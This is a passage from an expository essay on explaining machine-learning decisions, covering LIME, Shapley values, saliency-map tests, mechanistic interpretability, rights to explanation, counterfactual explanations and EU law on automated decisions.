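*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects more broadly that readable models can't adequately handle many real problems. It cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. Rudin could accept this, since she considers banning a black box only where a readable model performs equally well, but she says she has never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. *No silver bullet* points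 out that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition, which would make such a ban hard to enforce. It seems hard to object to Rudin's milder proposal that anyone who introduces a black box should have to report how well readable models do on the same task.

A readable model can still be wrong, like the one that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk, but people have a chance to see the mistake before anyone acts on it.

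### LIME: explaining one output at a time

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a post-hoc method that can explain any classifier because it needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs.

For example, a program might sort messages from two online discussion groups, one about atheism and one about Christianity, and give one message a 90 percent probability of coming from the atheism group. LIME makes thousands of variants of that message by deleting words at random, and runs the program on each. It weights each variant by its similarity to the original, so a variant missing one word counts for more than one missing most of its words. Finally, it fits a simple formula to the results, in which each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The formula may include only a few words, perhaps ten, and the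 amounts next to them are the explanation.

To use invented numbers, say the probability drops to 0.30 without the word "Posting", to 0.88 without "God", and to 0.28 without either. The formula

0.28 + 0.60 (if "Posting" is present) + 0.02 (if "God" is present)

then fits all four results exactly. "Posting" accounts for nearly everything, although it comes from the message's header and has nothing to do with religion.

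Ribeiro and colleagues found this problem in a real classifier. It correctly classified 94 percent of the test messages. But the word "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those came from the atheism group. On web pages about atheism and Christianity, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3 percent. A second version, trained without many of these accidental clues, scored lower on the test messages (88.6 percent) but higher on the web pages (69 percent). Someone comparing only test accuracy would have chosen the worse classifier, but people with no training in machine learning could usually pick the better one after seeing explanations.

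Another experiment used a deliberately bad classifier of wolves and huskies, trained on photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Twenty-seven graduate students saw ten of its outputs, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the classifier at first, but only three did after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow. The number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25.

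Another test measured faithfulness directly, on readable classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten words for any review. LIME recovered over 90 percent of those words. This is good evidence that its explanations are faithful, though people need LIME mainly for much more complicated models.

LIME has limits that Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. If a model labels sepia-toned photos "retro", no particular patch of the photo is responsible, so an explanation in terms of patches will miss the reason. If small changes to the input change the output in a complicated way, no simple formula will fit it well, but engineers can measure how bad the fit is and tell the user. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to its random sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the sampling makes the explanations uncertain in a way users should not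 overlook. Running LIME several times on the same case is an easy way to check whether the explanation changes.

### Shapley values

Another popular method, SHAP, is based on the Shapley value from game theory, a way to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use it to divide a model's output among the facts the model was given.

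Suppose a bank's model predicts a 0.2 risk of default when it has no information about an applicant. The prediction is 0.5 with only his income known, 0.3 with only his debt known, and 0.8 with both known. Together the two facts raise the predicted risk by 0.6, but how much each contributes depends on which is added first.

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.3 | 0.3 |
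| Debt first | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The Shapley values are the averages, 0.4 for income and 0.2 for debt, and they add up to 0.6. Ten facts can be ordered in over 3.6 million ways, so programs usually estimate the averages.

Lundberg and Lee consider methods that divide up the output by assigning each fact an amount and adding the amounts together. They prove that this is the only such method that meets three conditions. The amounts must add up to the output, and a missing fact must get nothing. If the model changes so that a fact makes at least as much difference as before, whatever else is known, its share must not fall.

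These conditions are sensible, but an explanation can meet them and still leave out something a person may want to know. Another model might predict 0.6 from income alone and 0.4 from debt alone, and otherwise give the same figures as the first. Its Shapley values would also be 0.4 for income and 0.2 for debt, so nobody could tell the two models apart from these values. Yet in the new model the two effects add up, whereas in the original a low income and a large debt together raise the prediction by more than the sum of their separate effects.

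It is also unclear what a model's output should be when someone's income is treated as unknown, since the model needs some number to run. Lundberg and Lee's definition averages the model's output over people who share the known facts. This can give credit to a fact that the model never uses. Say a model uses only income, and predicts a risk of 0.8 for low earners and 0.2 for everybody else. Half of all applicants are low earners, and they all live in one postcode, while everybody else lives in another. The average prediction is 0.5, but for a low earner it rises to 0.8 once either income or postcode is known. The increase of 0.3 is split equally between the two facts, so the postcode gets 0.15, the same as income.

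Programs often treat the facts as independent instead, to simplify the computation. Income then gets the full 0.3 and the postcode gets nothing, which is faithful to the model. But the program has to query the model about combinations that may not exist, such as a high earner in the poor postcode.

Rudin makes a similar objection to the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted its own simple model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that includes race can reproduce the scores even if COMPAS doesn't use race. She proposes calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. A summary can still reveal something important, such as the fact that one group gets worse scores, but it doesn't show how the scores came about.

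### Do explanations depend on the model?

For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a photo that supposedly mattered most to the output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed two ways to test these maps. One is to replace the weights a network learned in training with random numbers and compare the maps before and after. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned. The other is to train a second network on the same photos with shuffled labels and see whether its maps differ from the original's.

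According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some well-known methods failed, including guided backpropagation, whose maps did not depend on the network's weights or training data. Such maps may still look convincing because saliency maps tend to highlight edges, and a dog's outline seems like a good reason to classify an image as a dog.

Later studies qualified this result. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods did respond to changes in a network's weights if they left its gradients unmodified. Gradients measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome also depends on the task. When an image contained several objects and only one determined the label, even guided backpropagation passed, producing maps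 for trained networks that clearly differed from those for a random one. This makes sense, because a map of a picture containing only a single digit has little else to highlight.

A map that passes these tests may still show only which part of a photo affected the output, not how. Rudin illustrates this with a photo of a husky and two maps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", which look essentially the same.

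Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024). According to Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), they showed that many popular methods can do no better than random attribution, but that methods designed for a specific task can be reliable. For example, a customer might want to know whether paying off a little of his debt would lower his predicted risk. The model uses only debt, the average prediction is 0.2 and his is 0.5. Because the attributions have to add up to the difference, debt gets 0.3 however the model treats people with slightly less debt. The predicted risk might rise steadily with debt, or it might peak just below his level, so that paying off a little would raise his risk. The attribution is the same in both cases, so it can't answer his question, but the bank can easily do so by running the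 model again with a slightly smaller debt.

### When explanations disagree

*How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) cites studies in which LIME and SHAP rarely agreed. This doesn't always mean that one of them is wrong. Suppose LIME gets the same four predictions for the loan applicant as before: 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8. If it weights them equally, its formula gives income 0.4 and debt 0.2, just like the Shapley values. If it gives almost no weight to the variant with both facts missing, because that is the least like the real application, it gives income about 0.5 and debt about 0.3. Both results are correct, but they measure different things. The second pair is how far the prediction falls when one fact is removed and the other stays, while the first pair averages that drop with the drop when the other fact is already missing.

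*Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) points out that an output can almost always be explained in more than one way, and that some explanations may be "fairwashed", meaning that they make a model look fairer than it is. A bank with several explanations to choose from may well show customers the one that mentions their income and not the one that mentions their postcode. Deliberate deception is also possible. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated on real cases but not on the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP generate, so the explanations hid the discrimination.

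Schuster and Boge propose two criteria for explanations. First, each method should give similar explanations for similar models or cases and different explanations for different ones. Second, methods with the same goal should agree about the same case, but not when the cases are different. They want each method to meet the first criterion before it is compared with others, since several bad methods might agree by accident.

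These criteria help catch bad explanations, but they could also count against good ones. The CORELS rules predict arrest for both a man of 20 and a man of 21 who each have three prior offences. The prediction is based on age and sex for the 20-year-old, and on age and record for the 21-year-old. The faithful explanations therefore differ, even though the cases are very similar and the outputs are the same. Schuster and Boge allow for some exceptions, say that how similar cases must be depends on context, and accept that consistent explanations can still be wrong.

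They are too pessimistic, though, in saying that consistency is generally the only available way to make explanations more trustworthy, because researchers usually lack a correct explanation to compare with. Ribeiro and colleagues created correct explanations for comparison by training models that used a known set of words. Researchers can also change whatever an explanation identifies as important and see whether the output changes.

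### Looking inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to find out which calculations inside a network produce an output. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues did this for a small network they had trained to do addition that wraps around, as on a clock face. They found that it turned the numbers into rotations and combined them.

By 2025 researchers could trace some steps in large language models too. Anthropic's researchers asked one of the company's models for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". When they replaced the internal activity that corresponded to Texas with activity that corresponded to California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a highlighted word, because it shows that an intermediate step affected the answer. But they traced the steps using a simpler stand-in for the model, and they reported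 that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In 2026 researchers could explain particular behaviours of large models but not a whole model.

Schuster and Boge describe a general trade-off between how faithful an explanation is and how easy it is to understand. The most faithful explanation of a network would be a complete description of it, which nobody could understand. A short explanation has to leave something out, and the user needs to know whether the omission matters to her.

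### From the model to the world

Scientists often want to use a model to learn about the world. Suppose a network predicts a disease accurately, and a faithful explanation shows that it relies on a certain protein. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that this doesn't show that the protein helps cause the disease, however reliable the model and however faithful the explanation. A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens, and an explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reaches those predictions. Both conditions can hold even if the model reaches its predictions in a different way from how the world produces the outcomes.

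One of their examples is a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues of networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted, among other things, the markers that label the left or right side of the body. When the researchers swapped these markers between positive and negative images, the output changed far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The positive and negative X-rays had come from different sources, and the markers indicated the source. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The maps were faithful, but they highlighted the markers in the same way as the lungs, so people had to know something about X-rays to recognize that only the lungs were relevant.

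Oh and Jin then consider a false clue that works everywhere anyone can test. Perhaps sick patients always lie in a different position from healthy ones during an X-ray, so that a network can predict the disease from position alone. In every test, this network would make the same predictions as one that detects the disease itself, so nobody could tell the two apart from their test records. To distinguish them, researchers would need a sick patient lying in a healthy patient's position. They might have to create such a case by editing an image, or find a ward where everybody lies the same way.

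I think this example shows a limit of testing more than of explanation. The two networks have identical records, but faithful explanations of them would differ. A radiologist who read that a network relied on the patient's position would know what to check. But it is hard to get an explanation that mentions position, because a saliency map might just highlight the outline of the body.

Their last case is a model that is right about everything and uses no false clue. For comparison, suppose a clerk adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time and gets 5,050. One program adds them in the same way, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both programs agree with the clerk however many numbers there are. A faithful explanation of the second program mentions multiplication, which the clerk didn't use. Someone who knows only that her program always agrees with the clerk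 can't tell which of the two she has. Oh and Jin conclude that if she takes the explanation to describe the clerk and happens to be right, she is merely lucky.

One reply is that scientists can build what they know about the world into the model, so it must share some of the world's structure. Oh and Jin accept this but say the knowledge then comes from the scientists' assumptions, not from the explanation. They add that a more detailed account of a network's mechanisms would still describe only the network.

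Oh and Jin go too far, I think, when they argue that reliability and faithfulness can't justify a claim about the world because a scientist could have both and still be wrong. The same is true of nearly all evidence. A positive medical test can give a doctor good reason to think a patient is ill if most positive results are correct, even though a false positive looks the same to her. So it matters how often accurate models work in the same way as the things they predict. Oh and Jin say that machine learning models ordinarily work differently from their targets. If they are right, a faithful explanation of an accurate model is weak evidence about causes, but their argument depends on this claim about actual models as well as on logic.

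### Hypotheses worth testing

Two years earlier, Oh defended post-hoc explanations, arguing that they suggest hypotheses scientists can test. An explanation of a diagnostic model might point to a biological mechanism, which researchers can then check against other evidence. He adds that human experts also explain their judgments after the fact, and not always accurately. In studies, what experts paid attention to often differed from how they explained their reasoning, yet people still rely on experts.

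This comparison supports a weaker conclusion than Oh wants. When a chess master chooses excellent moves but gives inaccurate accounts of how she found them, we have reason to rely on her moves but not on her accounts. The comparison gives people no reason to believe an explanation of a model unless someone has tested explanations of that kind.

The point about hypotheses is stronger, and the 2026 argument doesn't refute it. Oh and Jin allow that explanations can provide candidates for how something might work, as long as scientists have outside evidence or a way to test them. People can measure how useful these candidates are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proteins affect a disease. Researchers who test 20 at random will find 0.2 of them on average. If an explanation of a model points to 20 proteins and five turn out to matter, it has saved the researchers a great deal of work, even though only the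 experiments show which five. A method that does no better than random attribution would be useless even for this, and Oh explicitly excludes such methods from his defence.

### Which errors can an explanation expose?

Explanations are best at exposing a model's reliance on something people already know is irrelevant, such as snow, a word in a message header or a marker on an X-ray. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a case in which patients' ID numbers were strongly correlated with the diagnosis in both the training and the test data. This would be hard to notice from the predictions but obvious from an explanation that listed the ID number. Even Rudin accepts that explanations can help here. She thinks one would have revealed that a network relied on the word "portable", which appeared on X-rays from one type of machine.

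Explanations are much less useful when the highlighted feature looks relevant. A map that highlights a lung doesn't show whether the network has detected pneumonia there or something harmless that often accompanies it. Explanations also won't reveal that doctors mislabelled the training cases, since a model can rely on sensible features and still reproduce the doctors' mistakes. They can't show that a bank has set its cut-off too high either, because that depends on the costs of error and not on how the model arrived at its score.

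An explanation that looks wrong therefore gives more reason for doubt than one that looks right gives for confidence. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain how a Google network classified a photo that included an acoustic guitar. The network's top answer was "electric guitar", with a probability of 0.32, and LIME highlighted the fretboard. They say this should increase people's trust in the network, because it was not behaving unreasonably. Perhaps it should, a little, but the answer was still wrong, and a doctor who gets a sensible explanation for a wrong diagnosis may be less likely to check it.

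## Who needs an explanation, and how much is enough?

A patient whose doctor treats her because of an alert mainly wants the alert to be right. An applicant whose bank turns him down may also want to know why, even if the bank's model is accurate, because he has to decide whether to complain, wait, or change his finances. Some philosophers think neither has a right to an explanation if the system is reliable and people use it properly. Others think the applicant does, though they disagree about what the explanation should contain.

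### Drugs that nobody can explain

Alex John London made the best-known case against requiring explanations of AI decisions in medicine by comparing opaque AI to drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. London argues that trial results in medicine are often better supported than the theories that would explain them, and he does not regard the use of such drugs as a failure of medicine.

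Theories have also misled doctors. For years, surgeons removed as much tissue as they could from women with breast cancer because they believed this would make the cancer less likely to return. A patient who asked her surgeon why would have received a clear and plausible explanation, but trials later showed that the theory behind it was false.

London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where engineers know enough about the relevant causes to explain why a bridge will carry its load. So his argument applies to fields like medicine, where theory is weak and testing is possible. A hospital that chooses a less accurate model because people can understand how it works may be putting patients at risk.

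But the more accurate model does not always lead to better care. Suppose an opaque model flags 90 of every 100 ill patients and a readable one flags 85. If doctors act on 80 percent of the opaque model's alarms and 90 percent of the readable one's, they will treat 72 ill patients with the first model and 76 or 77 with the second. London could accept this, since a trial of doctors using each model would show which leads to better care without anyone explaining either model.

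His argument is harder to extend to the bank. The patient and her doctor both want her to get well, so evidence that the treatment works gives her most of what she needs. The applicant and the bank want different things. Evidence that the model predicts defaults well gives the bank a reason to use it but doesn't show the applicant that the bank treated him fairly.

### Justifying a decision without explaining it

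In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) try to cover such decisions too. They hold that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain its outputs. They call a model justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical justification for how the expected benefits and harms of using it fall on different people.

They rely on a distinction from the philosophy of action. A motivating reason moves somebody to act, while a normative reason counts in favour of the act. In their example, John thinks he may have caught a disease that spreads through blood. He donates blood because the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. This motivating reason explains what he did but doesn't justify it, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone else at risk.

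According to Babic and colleagues, post-hoc methods such as LIME and Shapley values are supposed to supply motivating reasons but fail to do so. They argue that a justification needs only normative reasons, which people can give by moral argument. They compare this with an appeal court, where the judges ask whether the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion are sound and don't try to find out what actually motivated her.

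Their main example is Tom, a patient whom an automated system has placed low in the queue for a kidney. To justify his place, the hospital would consider how badly he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how many years of good health he would gain compared with other patients. It might also insist that race and religion play no part in the ranking.

Babic and colleagues then describe an extreme version with 100 patients in the queue. Fifty are white, in their fifties and in poor health, and fifty are Black, in their twenties and in good health. The system gives the first fifty places to the white patients, and Tom, who is Black, comes 57th. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this, but they consider one possible defence, that a lottery set the order. Some people think a lottery is fair whatever its result.

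This attempt reveals a problem for their view, because a lottery can justify Tom's place only if the hospital held one. In the extreme case, where all fifty white patients come first, nobody would believe that it had, since a fair lottery would produce that result about once in 10²⁹ draws. But if white patients had received 28 of the first fifty places, the result would be unremarkable, since a fair lottery would give them at least 28 about 16 percent of the time. Nobody could tell from the queue alone whether it came from a lottery or from a system that slightly favoured white patients, and Tom has a complaint only in the second case.

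The same is true of the rule that race must never enter into the ranking. The rule is about how the system ranks people, and moral argument can't show whether the system follows it. Babic and colleagues mention in a footnote a similar exception to the appeal court comparison, that it would matter if the trial judge had taken a bribe.

Still, the hospital can find out whether race made a difference without a full explanation. If the system records Tom's race, the hospital can change that entry, leave everything else the same and run the system again. For some questions, the outcomes are enough. In another of their examples, a hospital treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak and turns away Black patients four times as often as white ones. The white patients may be sicker, or the hospital may be failing to recognise illness in Black patients. It could find out by re-examining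 a sample of the people it turned away.

So Babic and colleagues are right that the hospital doesn't need a complete account of its model to justify using it. But justifying one person's result sometimes requires knowing which facts about him made the difference, which we can't learn from normative reasons alone.

### Acting for oneself

Even a sound justification may not help someone decide what to do next. In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a model for evaluating teachers, and used its results in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how officials could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain.

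Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from this case and from Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest and execute Josef K. without ever telling him the charge. She argues that people have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their interests to those in power and to pursue them within an institution's rules. Josef K. can't do this because he doesn't know what he is accused of. A teacher who knows how the city will judge her can prepare for it, and if it fires her anyway and she knows why, she can point out a mistake.

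Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to explanations if explanations protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose no burden that anyone could reasonably reject. She thinks the interest is important enough when an institution has power over people who can't realistically avoid it. This covers courts and many employers and lenders, whether or not they use computers, because decisions made by clerks can be as opaque as those made by an algorithm.

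She wants institutions to explain which rules they apply, what justifies those rules, and what generally causes their decisions across the population, but not every step of a calculation. Experts would help people understand these explanations for free. Her view is closer to that of Babic and colleagues than it may seem, since they also want institutions to defend their rules, but they say less about planning. "We lend only to people who are likely to repay" may be a good justification, but it doesn't tell an applicant whether to pay off his credit card or wait for a pay rise.

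Other arguments for explanation appeal to political legitimacy. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) cites Reuben Binns's version of public reason, which holds that institutions should be able to justify their rules and decisions by principles that citizens share, not by claims that some could reasonably reject. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it, and that opaque systems may make this impossible.

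These arguments are strongest for public bodies such as courts and tax offices. But they more clearly support a duty to publish and defend the rules than a duty to explain each refusal. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No Right to an Explanation*, deny that public reason gives people a right to an explanation, and think that in most cases no such right exists. Vredenburgh's argument seems better for individual decisions, because a bank can publish an excellent lending policy and still refuse someone because it has confused him with a person of the same name.

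The demands that explanations make are a more serious problem for her. According to Huang and Grote, critics complain that a right to explanation would require more of institutions than current standards do, and that most people lack the statistical knowledge to use what they were told. This is one reason many researchers prefer a kind of explanation that is easy to produce and read.

### "Had your income been higher"

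A counterfactual explanation tells a person how the output would have changed if some facts about them had been different, for instance that the bank would have granted the loan if they had earned more. Sandra Wachter and colleagues popularised the method for automated decisions in 2017. A program searches for the smallest change to the applicant's data that would make the model approve the loan, then reports that change. The program needs only the model's outputs, so nobody has to understand how the model works.

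Suppose a bank's score is the applicant's income in thousands of euros, minus half his debt in thousands, minus 6 if he lives in a certain postcode. The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 20. An applicant from that postcode earns 28,000 euros and owes 10,000, so he scores 28 − 5 − 6 = 17. He would have got the loan if he had earned 3,000 euros more, owed 6,000 less, or lived in another postcode.

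All three statements are true, but they have different uses. The first two help him get a loan later, which researchers call recourse. The third may help him contest the decision. Huang and Grote call a decision contestable if the person it concerns, the decision subject, gets information that gives him grounds to demand that the institution revoke it. The information has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but it doesn't have to prove that the decision was wrong.

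A program that reports only the smallest change may never mention the postcode. The meaning of "smallest" is also unclear, since someone has to decide whether 3,000 euros of income is a bigger change than a new address. A bank could choose a measure that hides whatever would embarrass it, which Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call explanation hacking. Huang and Grote therefore argue that people should be able to rely on any counterfactual in which an unacceptable fact makes the difference, however large the change.

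Counterfactuals can also mislead people about recourse. If the applicant changes jobs to earn another 3,000 euros, he may be refused again because the model also gives points for years with one employer. The statement about income was true only if everything else stayed the same.

To contest a decision, people often need other facts as well as an explanation. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, failed to get several low-skilled service jobs after doing badly on personality tests. To object, he needed to know that a better test score would have got him an interview. He also had to show that his illness had lowered his score and that it didn't affect his work. Reports from earlier jobs helped him show that his work was unaffected, but another applicant with the same score might have none.

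Discrimination can also involve a combination of characteristics. Huang and Grote describe a model that rejects a woman who isn't white and would still reject her if only her race or only her gender were different, but would accept her if she were a white man. To rule out such cases, a tester has to try every combination of changes. With three characteristics that have two values each, there are 7 possible changes, and with ten there are 1,023. If the model's data don't include race, the tester can't test it directly and has to look at facts that may stand in for it, such as a postcode.

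Sometimes a model relies on a fact that is acceptable to use but misleading about one person. In another of their examples, a model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. This is reasonable in general, since vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan, your predicted risk would be lower" gives him good grounds to object, but only if he knows enough medicine to recognise them.

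Mistakes in the data are easier to find by asking people to confirm that the bank's records about them are correct, as Huang and Grote recommend, than through explanations. Suppose the bank's applicant owes 4,000 euros and somebody typed 10,000. The statement about debt would reveal the error, but the statement about income would not.

Huang and Grote also propose that decision subjects should be able to choose their own counterfactuals and query the model several times, with help from a case worker who knows the model and the relevant law. A case worker might have suggested that Behm ask about the personality test. The institution would have to limit the number of queries, because someone with enough answers could copy the model or infer private information about other people. The proposal would cost money, and they leave open how much is tolerable.

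If applicants can make only a limited number of queries, it would make sense for them to divide the work with a regulator. A regulator with full access to the model could run all 1,023 changes on thousands of applications, which no applicant could do. Applicants could use their few queries on things that only they know about, such as an illness or a debt they have already paid. They would still need a way to learn what the regulator had found about their own cases.

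### Are people any easier to explain?

Human decisions are often opaque too. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people are frequently wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards, so demanding more transparency from machines would be a double standard.

*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters 2022) discusses an experiment that defenders of this argument cite. Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people photos of two faces and asked them to pick the more attractive one. Using sleight of hand, the experimenters then gave them the photo they had not picked and asked them to justify their choice. Most didn't notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made. A loan officer's explanation of why she refused an applicant might be no more accurate.

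Zerilli concludes in *Explaining machine learning decisions* that people often don't need a complete or fully faithful account of a model to judge whether its decision is justified. A rough description in terms of beliefs and goals, like those people give of one another, can be enough if it is a good guide to what the system does.

Peters replies that when people give reasons, they tend to act on them afterwards. In follow-up studies, people who had defended the wrong face went on choosing it. In another study, experimenters misled people about their own ratings of a political statement. Many still held the opinion falsely attributed to them a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it. A recruiter who says she rejected someone for lack of experience also has an incentive to start applying that standard, because she will attract criticism if she ignores experience in the next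 case. Producing a post-hoc explanation of a model does not change how the model makes later decisions.

This is a real difference, but it mostly helps people whose cases come up later. If the recruiter's stated reason was false, the person she has already rejected still has a false explanation. Her later consistency may even make it harder for him to discover that it was false.

An institution can also make commitments that its model can't. The bank could promise the applicant a loan if he earns 3,000 euros more within a year and owes no more than he does now, and keep that promise even if it has replaced the model by then. Peters compares a single person with a single system and doesn't consider combinations of the two.

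Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, thinks both sides have chosen the wrong comparison. People expect an ordinary person to give reasons others can follow, but they accept a specialist's judgment without being able to follow her reasoning, and they are usually right to do so. Ross suggests that people could sometimes rely on opaque AI in a similar way if they had other good grounds for trust. The comparison is imperfect, because another specialist can question the first one's reasoning, while perhaps nobody can follow a large network's.

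As Ross notes, Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that there is a double standard and defend it. One good reason is that some information is easier to get from a model than from a person. A bank can change an applicant's postcode and rerun its model in a second, but it can't ask a loan officer to forget the applicant and judge him afresh. Another reason is that a fault in the model may affect applicants at every branch. It can therefore be fair to hold the software to a higher standard, even if the loan officer is just as opaque.

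### What different people need to know

How much explanation a person needs depends on what they have to do with it. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, distinguishes between a system's developers, its users, its regulators, the people who decide to adopt it and the people who receive its decisions. He argues that explanations serve two purposes, which are to give people who receive decisions good grounds for trust and to keep people who make decisions in charge of them. He regards making a system explicable as a duty that other duties can outweigh, for instance when a more accurate diagnosis matters more or an emergency leaves no time to explain.

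The table applies this approach to the bank and the hospital, and adds courts.

| Who | What they need to know | For what purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which inputs the model relies on, where it fails and where its data came from | To find and correct faults |
| Professional user, such as a doctor or loan officer | What the output means, how often it is right in similar cases and what it leaves out | To decide whether to follow it in this case |
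| Decision subject | That the institution used a system, what data it holds, which facts made the difference and how to object | To plan, correct errors and contest the decision |
| Regulator | The system's purpose, its test results for different groups and how it responds to altered data | To decide whether institutions may use it and to find patterns of discrimination |
| Court | What the system and the staff each contributed to this decision, with evidence that the institution's account is true | To decide whether the decision was lawful and what remedy to order |

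Details of how the network works are most useful to the developer. The decision subject can do without them, but he needs facts about his own case that a regulator may never look at. A court may need more than the decision subject does, because it has to check the bank's explanation as well as understand it.

The professional user is a harder case. Ferrario and Loi argue in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* that explanations do not contribute to a doctor's trust in a system, if trust means relying on it without monitoring. But explanations may give patients grounds to trust the doctor and the system together, because patients want a doctor who doesn't trust the system completely. Explanations provide those grounds only if they help doctors catch errors, which has to be tested in experiments.

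Institutions don't have to produce all this for every output. Babic and colleagues think that justifying each prediction in high-speed financial trading would make no sense, but that someone refused scarce medical care may have a right to a justification. For decisions in between, they suggest giving a justification to people who apply for one.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An institution may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law allows them. In the first two cases, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles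 the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Legal scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to explanation, as *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes. Two judgments of the EU Court of Justice have since made the law much clearer.

The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency (case C-634/21). After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA about her score. It described its method in broad terms but kept the weights of the factors secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. On SCHUFA's view, an agency and a lender could divide a decision between them so that neither had to answer for it under Article 22.

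The second judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), came in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of a credit agency's automated assessment. The Court held that she could require a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result.

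This comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations, and Huang and Grote's objections suggest that such explanations could protect customers poorly if the company chooses which differences to mention. But the Court also connected the right to information with the right to contest the decision. If a postcode had made the difference, a bank that mentioned only income would arguably not have explained the principles it applied. A company also can't refuse simply because its method is a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

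Article 22 covers only solely automated decisions, so it may not apply if a loan officer considers the score along with other evidence and makes up her own mind. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act addresses such cases. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including many used for credit scoring and hiring. If such a decision significantly affects a person in a way that he considers harmful to his health, safety or fundamental rights, he can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already give him this right. It probably wouldn't cover the ward's alert system, because medical devices generally fall under a different part of the Act.

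Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for other uses. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, in a section on remedies, so the postponement may not affect it directly. But Article 86 depends on the Act's rules about which systems count as high-risk, so an applicant may find it hard to use before those rules apply. In the meantime, he can use his rights under the GDPR.

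## When is it reasonable to believe a language model's answer?

The guidebook writer who asked a chatbot when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened wants to know whether to print "1932". The chatbot's answer is a sentence that reads as if someone who knew the date had written it. It usually comes with no probability attached, unlike the score from the hospital's alert system, which people can compare with what happened to past patients.

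The chatbot runs on a large language model, which is a neural network. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, a stage called pretraining. In a second stage, post-training, they adjust the model to be more useful, partly by rewarding the kinds of answers that people prefer.

### Does a chatbot give testimony?

Philosophers call it testimony when one person tells another something and the other believes it on the speaker's word. Suppose the writer phones a librarian in Sydney, who says "1932". The librarian vouches for the answer by asserting it, so the writer can fairly blame her if she made it up.

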